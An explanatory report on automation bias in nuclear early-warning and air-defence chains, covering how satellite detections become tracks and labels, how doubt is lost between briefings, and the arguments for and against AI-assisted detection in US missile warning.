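# Automation bias in nuclear and air-defence decisions: how computer detection and tracking shape what leaders believe before a strike

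## From sensor reading to a leader's decision

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability warrants, even against contrary evidence. It is a particular worry in air defence and nuclear early warning because commanders do not observe an attack directly. Satellites and radars take readings, computers sort them, and an officer sees a label on a screen, such as "ballistic missile", "hostile aircraft" or "airliner". In the nuclear case, several more people relay the label before a president hears of it. If the label is wrong, much depends on whether the people who receive it have a way to detect the error and use it.

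In the early 1950s the United States began building SAGE, a network of computers at 24 command centres that sorted radar data to pick out incoming Soviet bombers. Sankaran (2019) notes in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* that long-range missiles soon made those centres too vulnerable to be worth keeping. The division of labour between detection and decision continued after SAGE. Today's early-warning network consists of the satellites, radars, computers and staff that detect and assess a possible missile attack. It feeds nuclear command and control, which is the people, procedures and equipment through which a state assesses, orders and carries out nuclear use. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, lists five functions of nuclear command and control in US doctrine.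 Early warning belongs to "situation monitoring", which is separate from "decision-making".

### Over-reliance and its opposite

Automation bias usually takes one of two forms (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024). An omission error is failing to notice or act because the automated system gave no alert. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who had left the driving to it, was killed. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from an automated system. The UK Post Office trusted a faulty accounting system, and 736 sub-postmasters were wrongly prosecuted for embezzlement despite substantial evidence that the system was to blame.

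A commission error, in which someone acts on a machine's wrong advice, does not by itself prove bias. An officer who has only the machine's label to go on may follow it without trusting the machine more than its record justifies. Showing bias requires knowing how reliable the machine generally was and what else the officer could have consulted. It therefore matters what the software discards at each stage of a warning and what people can still inspect.

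People also err in the other direction, by rejecting automated advice that is reliable enough to follow. This is called algorithm aversion. For example, an operator who has seen a radar system mislabel one aircraft may later overrule its correct labels. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a case of bias against automation, because the ship's computers showed the aircraft climbing while the crew reported it descending. The example is imperfect, since a crew under stress may misread a display it trusts.

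### From infrared reading to presidential briefing

The fullest public account of who receives what in the US network is still *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), which two senators wrote after two false alerts that June. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) covers later procedure. Hayes, who directs the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, works from a redacted 2011 instruction in which US Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces, set out how its warning system should run.

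A launch first appears as a bright spot in the infrared. According to *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a reference page by the Washington research institute CSIS, the SBIRS satellites scan large areas from geosynchronous and highly elliptical orbits and can also focus on a smaller area. Their detectors pick up both burning rocket motors and sunlight reflected from high clouds. To separate the two, engineers set a detection threshold, a brightness below which the system ignores a reading.

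Lawrie and Lomheim (2001), in *Advanced Electro-optical Space-Based Systems for Missile Surveillance*, analysed a hypothetical satellite that watches for short-range missiles. Its sensor subtracts the average background, which removes most of the scene but leaves the edges of clouds as specks. They assumed a heavily clouded scene and a detection threshold of 6 kilowatts per steradian (a measure of power radiated in a given direction). When each detector covered a patch of ground 1.8 kilometres across, about one background reading in 10,000 crossed the threshold. When the patch was 3.6 kilometres across, one in ten did. The finer sensor needs more detectors and a larger telescope, so it is heavier and more expensive. The tolerable rate of false crossings also depends on how much data the radio link to the ground can carry, so payload weight and bandwidth both help determine the threshold.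 Readings below the threshold are discarded, so officers further along the chain cannot review them.

Suppose a missile adds brightness *s* to a spot with background brightness *b*, and the system registers a detection when the total exceeds a threshold *T*. The chance of a false detection is P(*b* > *T*), and the chance of a miss is P(*b* + *s* < *T*). Raising *T* makes false detections rarer but misses more common, and only a better sensor reduces both. Raising *T* also delays detection, because a missile looks brighter as it climbs out of the thick lower air and takes longer to reach a higher threshold.

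Strategic Command accepts in its instruction that the rate of "anomalous" reports can be adjusted but not brought to zero. Commanders also want different settings for different purposes. For short-range missiles fired at forces in the field, they have adopted "assured" warning, accepting more false reports in return for speed. For an attack on North America, the instruction requires "unambiguous" warning. Hayes finds this word so often in the instruction, and information so rarely unambiguous, that he thinks designing a system around it may verge on the delusional. The same satellites and much of the same ground equipment serve both purposes.

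Lawrie and Lomheim's design requires three detections in four looks, two seconds apart, before it produces a report. If a single look catches a real missile 95 per cent of the time, this rule catches it about 99 per cent of the time. The rule also rejects isolated flickers, but a cloud edge that stays bright from one look to the next can get through.

Software then decides which successive detections come from one object and joins them into a track. It usually predicts where the object should be at the next look from its last estimated position and velocity, and searches a small region around that point. If it finds a detection inside the region, it adds it to the track and corrects the estimate. It either starts a new track from a detection outside the region or discards it. The software may merge two objects into one track if the region is too large, or split one object into two tracks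 if it is too small. Strategic Command's procedures for theatre warning include a drill for a "double release", in which a site reports a single missile under two track numbers. An officer who receives a track can usually see that it is short-lived or erratic, but will find it much harder to see that it should have been two tracks, because the rejected detections are no longer there to compare.

The next step is classification, which identifies what the track is. Hart and Goldwater describe a comparison of the observed infrared signature with those previously recorded from Soviet missiles. The system also uses location and direction of flight to separate launches that threaten the United States, its forces or its allies from those that do not. According to the instruction, correct typing matters because it "prompts certain actions at the operational and strategic levels". A genuine track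 can still be misclassified. In October 1979, for example, a radar at Mount Hebo picked up a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of low orbit, and the system reported a missile launch with a predicted impact.

That prediction comes from projecting the track forward. Early in the flight, the projection gives a "threat fan" of possible impact areas, which narrows as more detections arrive. In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine-launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands for training. One of them produced an unusual fan, and American officers convened a high-level conference about it. Unlike the staff who have the track data, an officer who sees only the predicted area cannot tell how much of its width is due to the missile and how much to the shortage of data.

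### Confirmation by a second kind of sensor

Dual phenomenology is the rule that two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles must confirm a warning. A satellite report is therefore checked against radar before anyone treats it as an attack. The satellites detect the heat of a burning motor, while the radars, which in 2011 stood in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England, among other places, bounce radio waves off the missile. Sunlight on a cloud can cause a false infrared detection, but it does not produce a radar track. Two satellites viewing the same plume from different angles do not satisfy the rule, though a second satellite view is also desirable because it fixes the missile's position in three dimensions.

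The rule's second reading arrives minutes after the first, because a radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon. Coverage can also be incomplete when Strategic Command rates a sensor system "green", since that rating requires coverage of only 75 per cent of the threat area. And the rule protects only against errors in the sensors. In June 1980 a faulty chip in the equipment that composed NORAD's outgoing messages caused other headquarters' screens to show missiles that neither satellites nor radars had detected.

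### The people in the chain

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the existing systems as semi-automated in detection and tracking, with human operators interpreting the results and assessing the threat. Under a directive from Space Operations Command (2022), part of the US Space Force, warning units send sensor information to the missile warning centres and to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command. The centres and NORAD then supply processed warnings and threat assessments to the president, the secretary of defense and the Canadian government, among others.

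NORAD's duty staff can telephone the sensor sites, which people above them cannot easily do. *Defensive Watch*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1985, described a procedure in which the command director contacted the sites immediately while the Pentagon's command centre opened a conference with the other headquarters. The site crew still had their own display and could look for a fault. NORAD's commander then gave an assessment with high or low confidence, and high confidence depended on agreement between more than one type of sensor. That single rating has to summarise a good deal of doubt about clouds, coverage and the quality of a track.

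Other headquarters could independently check only part of NORAD's analysis. In 1980 the satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to four command posts: NORAD, Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon's command centre and its alternate. NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis, so their duty officers could compare two separate computations. Data from all other sensors, including the northern radars that would track intercontinental missiles, went only to NORAD, and the other posts received just the results. An officer at the Pentagon could therefore spot a NORAD error about a submarine launch by checking the second display, but had no radar data for checking NORAD's reading of the northern radars.

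The conferences came in three grades. Duty officers held a missile display conference to evaluate a detection. If NORAD's commander thought a threat possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and set off precautions to help forces survive. A missile attack conference would bring in the president. Hart and Goldwater give the numbers:

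| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Real objects, the rocket body and the Soviet training launch, led to two of the four threat assessment conferences. The other two came from computer problems, one from simulated data in the live system and one from the faulty chip.

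A president who joined such a call would hear a summary and a level of confidence, and would have minutes at most to respond. He could ask whether satellites and radars agreed and whether the political situation made an attack plausible, but he could not examine a track himself. This matters most if he is considering launch under attack, which means firing nuclear weapons after warning of an incoming strike and before it lands. The physicist Richard Garwin, whom Sankaran quotes, thought the system left the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors and the communication systems". Hart and Goldwater concluded nearly the opposite from the June alerts. In their view, the country depended on its computers but was not controlled by them, because trained staff judged the data at every step. Both descriptions can be accurate because they concern different people. The staff who rejected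 the June data could look at sensor feeds, while a president would have had to rely on the staff's judgment.

In 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. But he expects AI in neighbouring intelligence and sensor systems to influence nuclear decisions, and leaders may not know that it has shaped what they are told.

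### The air-defence chain

A warship or missile battery runs through a similar sequence with far fewer people. Radar returns become a track. The crew or the software sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers with a code. The track is then classified, for example as friend, unknown or hostile, based on its position, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions, and an engagement order may follow. Kahn and colleagues compare how crew and computer divide this work in two American systems, the Navy's ship-based Aegis and the Army's land-based Patriot.

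| Aegis setting | Patriot setting | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Manual identification | Labels each track and decides whether to fire |
| Identification doctrine | Automatic identification mode | Reviews the computer's label and decides whether to fire |
| Auto SM doctrine | Semiautomatic engagement mode | Fires, or declines to fire, at targets the computer has selected |
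| Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode | Can halt an engagement the computer has begun |

In every row except the last, a human is in the loop, meaning that the weapon does not fire until a person approves. Aegis also has a drop-track setting that removes tracks from the display if they match preset criteria for weather clutter and other spurious returns, so the crew may never see them.

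A correct identification friend or foe (IFF) reply is good reason to think an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply can mean an enemy, a civilian, or a broken transponder. A 1991 Navy training manual warned crews that the equipment might be malfunctioning and told them to send as many friendly aircraft as possible to the contact. If time was short and no correct reply came, however, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A missing reply therefore carries more weight when the crew has less time to investigate it.

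Over North America, air defenders could usually send an interceptor, whose pilot could identify an unknown aircraft by sight. GAO's *Attack Warning*, a 1986 report by the US Congress's auditors, describes regional centres that processed radar data, forwarded information about unknown aircraft to NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain complex, and controlled the interception. A ship's crew that believes it is under attack may have only the track, the IFF reply and an unanswered radio call, and minutes or seconds to weigh them. The crew is closer to the raw data than anyone at the Pentagon is during a missile warning, but no second headquarters runs its own computation, and a mistaken label can lead directly to a launch.

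### What outsiders can know

The outline of the missile-warning chain, its main sensors, its reporting lines and many definitions are public. Strategic Command released its 2011 instruction in 2018, after a freedom-of-information request, and newer rules may since have replaced it. By then the conferences had been renamed "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences. The censors removed the ten measures the command uses to grade its theatre warnings, some categories of mistyped event, and how to report if both main processing sites failed. The thresholds on the satellites in service are also secret, and Lawrie and Lomheim's figures illustrate the problem without describing any fielded sensor. Unclassified air-defence manuals cover the operating modes and a fair amount about training.

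The largest gap is the lack of current figures. Hart and Goldwater published a count of conferences in 1980, but Hayes found no current equivalent, although missile traffic has grown. He cites six to 20 missiles on a quiet shift at the satellites' control station in Colorado, and hundreds in a day during recent wars. Outsiders cannot work out how reliable the system's labels are, or say precisely how much trust in them would be too much, without knowing how many detections it dismisses and how many it wrongly keeps.

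## The view that the machine's classification settles the decision

Some people argue that the machine's classification settles the decision to fire back. They accept that a president told of an incoming attack can always refuse, but argue that software has by then determined whether missiles are on their way, and that he has no independent way to reach a different answer. In their view his approval is nominal, in that he would have given it even if the track had been false.

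This view predates the current interest in AI. Richard Garwin, who believed leaders were left to endorse the sensors' warning, saw launch under attack as a way to strengthen deterrence, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified records. One can accept his description of the leader's role and still think the policy worthwhile. Science for the People's *'Launch On Warning'*, a Cold War magazine article, went further, claiming that such a policy would leave the decision entirely to machines.

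Current versions of this view are narrower and assume a human in the loop. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security opposed a motion that the United States should rely more on AI in nuclear command and control. Even with a human in the loop, he said, "we would be ceding judgment to AI". He cited the Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 while "nominally in control". In *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (2018), Elsa Kania had already warned that having a person "notionally" in the loop is not enough. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) call the result "a procedural façade of control".

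### The label as a starting point

Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, imagine an algorithm trained to spot signs that a crew is fuelling a missile. For the same imagery, its display could read "fueling" or "preparing to launch". "Fueling" describes what the algorithm detects, while "preparing to launch" is a conclusion about intent. An analyst may look for more information after reading the first label but see less need to after reading the second.

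Amoroso and colleagues suggest that two habits of mind lie behind this view. One is anchoring, in which people's estimates stay close to the first figure or description they meet. The other, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described, is to build a story from the available information and ignore whatever is missing. They were discussing lists of bombing targets, but a missile warning also leaves information out, because the screen shows the label without the discarded detections that might have undermined it. An officer can accept the label without further work, but to reject it he has to find another explanation.

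In principle he should weigh the label against how likely an attack was beforehand. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives:

odds of attack after the label = odds before × P(label | attack) / P(label | no attack)

Suppose software labels 99 per cent of real attacks and one in 1,000 harmless tracks as "attack" (these figures are invented). The label then multiplies the odds of an attack by 990. On a quiet day, when an officer thinks the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000, the label raises that chance to about 1 per cent. In a crisis, when he already puts the chance at 1 in 100, the same label raises it to about 91 per cent. An officer who takes the label as the answer will report an attack on both days, and on the quiet day he will almost certainly be wrong.

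### How doubt disappears between briefings

In an invented example, software rates a new track as 60 per cent likely to be a missile, 25 per cent a harmless space launch and 15 per cent sunlight on cloud. The operator at the site telephones the warning centre and reports "probable, 60 per cent, one sensor". The officer who takes the call tells the several headquarters on the line "probable missile, inbound, awaiting radar". A senior aide, who has less than a minute with the president, then says, "We have an inbound missile."

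Each person in the chain has shortened the message, without lying, for a listener with less time. But the president no longer knows that there was a 40 per cent chance of something else, so he is unlikely to ask what else it might be. He also does not know that a radar reading is due. If two more aides confirm the report after hearing it from the same warning centre, he may count one observation three times. Starting from even odds, if one report justifies 60 per cent confidence, three independent reports of the same strength would justify 77 per cent. These three reports all repeat one observation, so they still justify only 60 per cent.

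NORAD's confidence rating offers some protection, since the president can at least see from a low rating that there is doubt. It is hard to establish from public records whether doubts do disappear in this way during missile warnings, and the best testimony comes from intelligence work. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, spoke to Keating (2026) for *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* after an AI-assisted report had misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo. She said that bad intelligence officers have always failed to brief the uncertainty in their sources or even to question where the data came from. With AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment", and the officer can see less of where the data originated.

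Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who opposed Scharre in the CSIS debate, conceded part of this. She wanted AI almost everywhere in nuclear command and control, but without authority to release weapons, and she argued that the person who decides must be accountable. She answered "No. You would not" when the moderator asked whether one could always trace who was responsible when AI had contributed to the information behind a decision.

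### Trust built in peacetime

Scharre describes a system that works well for years and gains its users' trust, then faces a crisis with conditions unlike any in its training data. "What is the training data set that we would use for nuclear war?" he asked, and answered that, thankfully, there is none.

A clean record is limited evidence that a system is reliable. If a system goes 1,000 days without falsely reporting an attack, an analyst can say with 95 per cent confidence that its rate of false reports is below about three per 1,000 days. That limit applies only to similar days, not to a day when an adversary has dispersed its forces, jammed some of the sensors and fired conventional missiles near its nuclear bases. Since no attack occurred during the 1,000 days, the record also does not show whether the system would recognise one.

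Scharre's point applies to some tasks more than others, however. Satellites routinely observe real missiles, so there is plenty of real data for software that detects a rocket plume or projects a flight path. Mineiro had mainly these tasks in mind. The shortage of data is far worse for software that infers the intent behind a launch, such as whether four missiles are a test, a conventional strike or the start of something larger. A good record at detecting plumes could easily lead people to trust judgments of intent that nobody has been able to test.

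Depp and Scharre think it unrealistic to expect someone to watch a machine perform well for hours and then correctly spot the moment it fails. Kania adds that people who rely on algorithms in daily life may become less willing to question them on duty.

### What an officer expects to be blamed for

Drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Amoroso and colleagues point out that someone who overrides a system "will be personally blamed if the override goes wrong", whereas someone who goes along with it can blame the system. This difference could be extreme in missile warning. An officer who dismisses a real attack may cause his country to lose its missiles, while passing on a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of his superiors' time, provided one of them catches the error.

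Let *D* be the blame he expects for dismissing a true warning and *F* the blame for forwarding a false one. If he wants to minimise his expected blame, he forwards any warning whose probability of being true exceeds *F* / (*F* + *D*). When *D* is 99 times *F*, he forwards any warning with more than a 1 per cent chance of being true.

A warning network should have a low bar for telling the next person. But this becomes dangerous if that person assumes a trained officer has examined the evidence and believes the warning. If everyone forwards any warning with at least a 1 per cent chance of being real, and assumes the person before required a much higher chance, a weak warning can reach the top looking as if several people had endorsed it.

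Fear of blame can also lead an officer to reject the machine's classification. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false alarm in 1983, said he had not wanted to be responsible for starting a world war. The strength of the incentive therefore depends on what an officer thinks will follow from his report. A junior officer who expects several more checks above him has less reason to share Petrov's fear.

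### No time for a second look

A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to reach its target, and detection, assessment and conference calls use up part of that time. Advocates of AI in early warning hope that faster processing will give leaders more time to decide, but Amoroso and colleagues argue that checking the software's output may use up the time saved. Even a system that scores very well in tests can make a rare mistake, and because one mistake could start a nuclear war, people would have to check the output every time. If the software saves three minutes and checking takes four, the leader has one minute less to decide. Skipping the check would preserve the three minutes but leave the leader without independent confirmation of the output. Machine-learning systems are also hard to check because they are opaque, and a reviewer may need to know why the software reached its answer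 before judging it.

This argument is strongest for software whose output only a person can verify. A radar that independently detects the same missile also provides a check, without taking any of the president's time. The argument is also weaker when there is no deadline. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) reported on a workshop where presenters were less worried about AI outputs that people could validate without time pressure than about those meant to support a rapid decision. Shanahan notes that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate in some nuclear scenarios. In those scenarios, human approval need not be a formality, although an early label may still have influenced what the staff looked for.

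### Personal bias and standing orders

An officer may follow a machine's label because he trusts it too much or because his procedures tell him to. In either case, an observer would see the label appear and the officer approve. But an officer following procedure may have serious private doubts, and training him to be more sceptical will not help if he can be disciplined for acting on them.

The 1991 Navy manual ordered deference when it required hurried crews to presume an enemy if an IFF reply was missing. Pressure from superiors can have a similar effect without a written rule. Amoroso and colleagues discuss press investigations into Israel's use of AI to generate bombing targets in Gaza, in which anonymous military sources described output rising "from 50 targets a year to 100 targets a day". One source said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Another said he spent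 about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male. If these accounts are accurate, automation bias may have contributed, but even an unbiased reviewer could hardly have checked much in 20 seconds. For Patriot, John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the 2003 shootdowns, attributed much of the crews' deference to how the Army had trained them.

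Orders to defer to a machine are sometimes correct. Lauren Kahn agrees that the human in the loop creates "a false sense of security", but in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) she describes Navy F/A-18 pilots keeping their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch. The flight computer sets the angle better than they can, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy can justify that rule because it launches aircraft constantly and can count what goes wrong, but nobody has a comparable record for nuclear attack.

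Personal bias and procedural deference need different remedies. To address personal bias, a military can change the display to show the evidence and the alternatives, or train officers on cases in which the machine is wrong. To address procedural deference, it has to rewrite the rule, allow more time, or stop rewarding approvals. It can test which is at work by suspending the rule in an exercise and giving the same officers the same evidence. Officers who still accept wrong labels that the evidence contradicts are showing bias.

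### What would count against the view

A high approval rate is weak evidence about whether officers check the software's labels. If the software is right 98 per cent of the time and officers approve 98 per cent of its labels, they may be checking every label with perfect accuracy, or approving almost everything and rejecting a few at random. Their approval is more than nominal if, under realistic time pressure, they reject wrong labels much more often than right ones. A more direct test would give two groups of officers identical sensor data with different labels. If both groups reached the same decisions, it would be hard to maintain that the label had settled the decision.

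Some historical evidence counts against this view. No known nuclear false alarm has led to a launch, and in June 1980 American staff rejected what their screens showed. Kania responds that another officer in Petrov's place might have trusted the system, which is plausible, but a single case cannot confirm it. The American alerts are also weak evidence about how presidents would act, since no president had to decide on them. Accidents are just as hard to interpret. Kania blames the Vincennes shootdown on too much trust in the ship's computers, while Kahn and her colleagues treated it as a case of too little trust.

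Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest a way to put a number on the question. They think that pledges of human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety" unless states can show that the probability of an accidental launch is below some limit, for example 1 in 10 million a year. Their method traces each way an accident could unfold and estimates the chance that every safeguard fails. In the simplest case:

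annual risk = false threat reports per year × share that automatic checks miss × share of those that people miss

If there is one false report a year and automatic checks miss one in 1,000, people could miss no more than one in 10,000 of the false reports that get through if the risk is to stay within the limit. If they missed one in 100, the risk would be 100 times the limit. If they missed nearly all of them, human approval would add almost no protection, as Scharre and Kania fear. The human miss rate is also the hardest to measure, because it covers only the false reports that have already passed the automatic checks, and those are likely to be the most convincing.

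## The view that better detection reduces the risk of mistaken attack

Supporters of more capable automation in early warning start from the point that people cannot approve a false report that never reaches them. If software produces fewer false reports, and exposes more of the ones it does produce, less depends on whether an officer notices an error in the few minutes he has. Supporters can hold this view and still accept that automation bias exists. An officer who accepts every label does no harm when the label is right, so more accurate labels reduce the risk even if he never learns to doubt them.

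Bartley Stewart is the data and AI officer at Space Systems Command, which develops and buys equipment for the US Space Force. In Space Systems Command's *The Guardian's Edge*, he says AI should make decisions faster, reduce the mental load on decision-makers, and make the underlying data more certain. He argues that improving any of these improves the decision. This overstates the value of speed, because a quicker decision about the same doubtful track is no better. The case for AI in early warning rests mainly on accuracy.

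### How software could catch more errors

John Stengel, a director at the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman, says in Defense News' *Northrop harnesses machine learning to aid Space Force missile parsing* (2024), "As sensors get more sensitive, the more false tracks we get." With a single brightness threshold, engineers can only trade false detections against misses. Machine learning can improve on this by judging a whole track on many features together. A cloud edge may look as bright as a rocket motor, but it does not accelerate and climb, so software that also considers speed and altitude can tell them apart.

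Agahi suggests that AI could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches. American warning computers already made such comparisons in 1980, so AI's advantage would be comparing more features and doing it faster.

Software can also speed up checks between sensors. It can use a satellite's track to calculate when and where a radar should pick up the same missile. If the radar is working and finds nothing there, the satellite's track is probably wrong. An officer can make the same check with two screens and a telephone, but not for dozens of tracks at once.

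Another use is finding faulty equipment. Agahi proposes that AI look for unusual patterns in sensor readings, so that operators can tell a malfunction from a threat. A common statistical method scores each reading by its distance from the expected value:

*z* = (measured value − predicted value) / usual error

A working sensor gives scores scattered around zero, mostly between −2 and 2. If one sensor scores near 4 for every object while its neighbours score normally, it is probably faulty. Even simpler checks can catch some faults without any AI. For example, a program that compared outgoing messages with incoming sensor data could have exposed NORAD's faulty chip in June 1980.

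Software can do less to give leaders more time, because faster processing cannot shorten the wait for a missile to rise above the radar's horizon. New satellites may help more. Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win* quotes Lieutenant Colonel Dan Groller of Space Systems Command, who expects satellites in lower orbits to follow hypersonic weapons that now disappear from view after their motors burn out. These satellites could give officers an earlier second look, but a second infrared reading would not satisfy dual phenomenology, which requires confirmation from two different kinds of sensor.

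Participants in the workshop behind the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) also worried that rapid AI analysis might encourage leaders to decide faster, leaving them less time. They noted that governments could create decision time in other ways, perhaps at lower risk, and that nobody had compared the options.

### American systems in use and planned

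According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US network already combines early-warning data using "classic" AI, in which programmers write the rules. The workshop's participants considered this one of the lower-stakes uses. They also thought that much of the US nuclear command system was too old to run modern AI in operations.

Machine learning has come closest to the warning chain in False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, a project Northrop was developing for the Space Force in 2024. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reports that Anita McCorvey, whose staff maintain the warning satellites' systems, won $3 million of the project's $5.4 million budget in an internal competition. Space Force personnel were then tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms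 for every real event. In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the algorithms removed 80 per cent of the false ones and kept all the real ones.

On those figures, about 240 false tracks would remain for every real one, and the monthly total would fall from 6,500 tracks to about 1,300. A single crew working around the clock and checking one track at a time would have about 33 minutes for each, up from less than seven. This would greatly reduce the demands on the crew's attention, although tracks do not arrive evenly and a crew is most likely to make mistakes in its busiest hour.

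However, the published figures are hard to reconcile with other evidence. At 1,200 false alarms for each real event, 6,500 events a month would include only about five real ones, whereas Hayes cites six to 20 missiles on a single quiet shift. The two counts may use different definitions or come from different stages of processing. Either way, outsiders cannot tell how much an 80 per cent cut in false tracks would reduce false warnings further up the chain. The software may mostly remove tracks that operators would have dismissed anyway.

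The weight of the trial's perfect record on real tracks also depends on how many real tracks it contained, which Sodders does not give. If the trial kept the ratio of one real track to 1,200 false ones, it included about 83. Losing none of 83 is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true loss rate as high as 3.5 per cent. If half of the 100,000 tracks were real, the limit would be about 0.006 per cent, which a warning service could accept much more easily.

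Accounts differ on what happens to a track that the software judges false. Stengel said the software would still show the doubtful track to the operator, who would decide. Sodders says operators would see fewer false events, and McCorvey speaks of "eliminating" irrelevant data. An operator who sees a flagged track can still catch a real missile that the software has misjudged, but saves less time than if the software had removed the track. If the software does remove it, the operator may miss a real missile, an omission error, and never find out. People also tend to check a system less as it becomes more reliable. An 80 per cent cut in false reports would bring no benefit if operators missed five times the share of errors they miss now.

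Northrop planned to deliver the software in early 2025. Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the ground stations for the SBIRS infrared satellites would begin using it that year. The Space Force does not appear to have announced whether they did.

It did announce a wider replacement of the satellites' ground software. On 23 September 2025, a squadron of Space Operations Command in Colorado accepted the second delivery of FORGE, a new system for processing missile-warning data. In its announcement, the command promised greater speed and accuracy but did not mention AI. Edwards (2025), in *SciTec’s FORGE Missile Warning System Achieves Space Force Operational Acceptance*, quotes Matt McHugh, executive director of the developer, SciTec, as saying that FORGE has "AI/ML throughout the stack" and greatly increases the system's sensitivity.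 Neither account gives an error rate. Greater sensitivity should mean fewer missed missiles, but by Stengel's reasoning it also means more false tracks for a later filter to remove.

FORGE has not yet taken over the most important watch, the round-the-clock national one. Its first site in Colorado handles regional events, and Sodders says that by early 2027 the system should be supporting the squadron that keeps the national watch.

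Public comparisons between operators and their software are scarce. The official DVIDS profile *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission* credits one operator with beating an automated task "100% of the time" and improving the speed and accuracy of missile reports. The profile does not identify the task, and because it was written to praise her, it is weak evidence about the system. But it suggests that automating a reporting task does not always improve it.

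The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, wants software that combines live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports. Its request for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, has a deadline of 24 September 2026. The software must display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. It must also provide a confidence score, its reasoning and a record of the data's sources. If aides passed that record on, a president could see when several reports repeat the same observation.

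The request also covers several degrees of human involvement. Alerts may go to an analyst who decides, to a person who supervises and can step in ("human-on-the-loop"), or into "automated workflows". The Defense Innovation Unit also wants the software to find "predictive threat behaviors", which is much harder than recognising a rocket plume.

Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) connects wider interest in such tools with the wars in Ukraine and Iran, where air-defence crews must quickly decide how to use scarce interceptors. A five-second limit suits those crews, but a president with several minutes would lose little by waiting another ten seconds for a more accurate answer. A system tuned for air defence may therefore sacrifice too much accuracy for speed when used for nuclear warning.

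Other ideas are less advanced. Space Systems Command suggests an application that would help a warning unit instantly identify the type of missile it is tracking, but only as an example of what AI could do. In March, *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making* (Edwards, 2026) reported on the framework that contains this example. The same year, Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was focusing on uses such as planning and intelligence analysis.

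The Space Force has retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, a missile-warning constellation dating from the 1970s, according to Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*. Its Space Development Agency is building a network of smaller satellites, with a goal of 154. An unreleased military report warned of a "high probability" that critical defects in the new network would be discovered only in orbit, according to a Bloomberg account in The Straits Times, *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects*. The report still credited the programme with "revolutionising" missile surveillance, and said the contractors were addressing the causes of its poor performance.

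### How much an alarm should count

A simple example with invented figures shows how much better accuracy can achieve. Suppose that on an ordinary day the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000,000. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is true is:

(0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001

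Suppose one would expect one attack and about 1,000 false alarms over a million days. An alarm would then be true about 0.1 per cent of the time. If engineers cut false alarms a hundredfold, to one day in 100,000, the same period would bring about ten. An alarm would then be true about 9 per cent of the time, so it would still probably be false.

If a crisis raises the daily chance of attack to 1 in 1,000, an alarm from the original sensor is true about 50 per cent of the time, although the sensor is no better than before. An alarm from the improved sensor is true about 99 per cent of the time.

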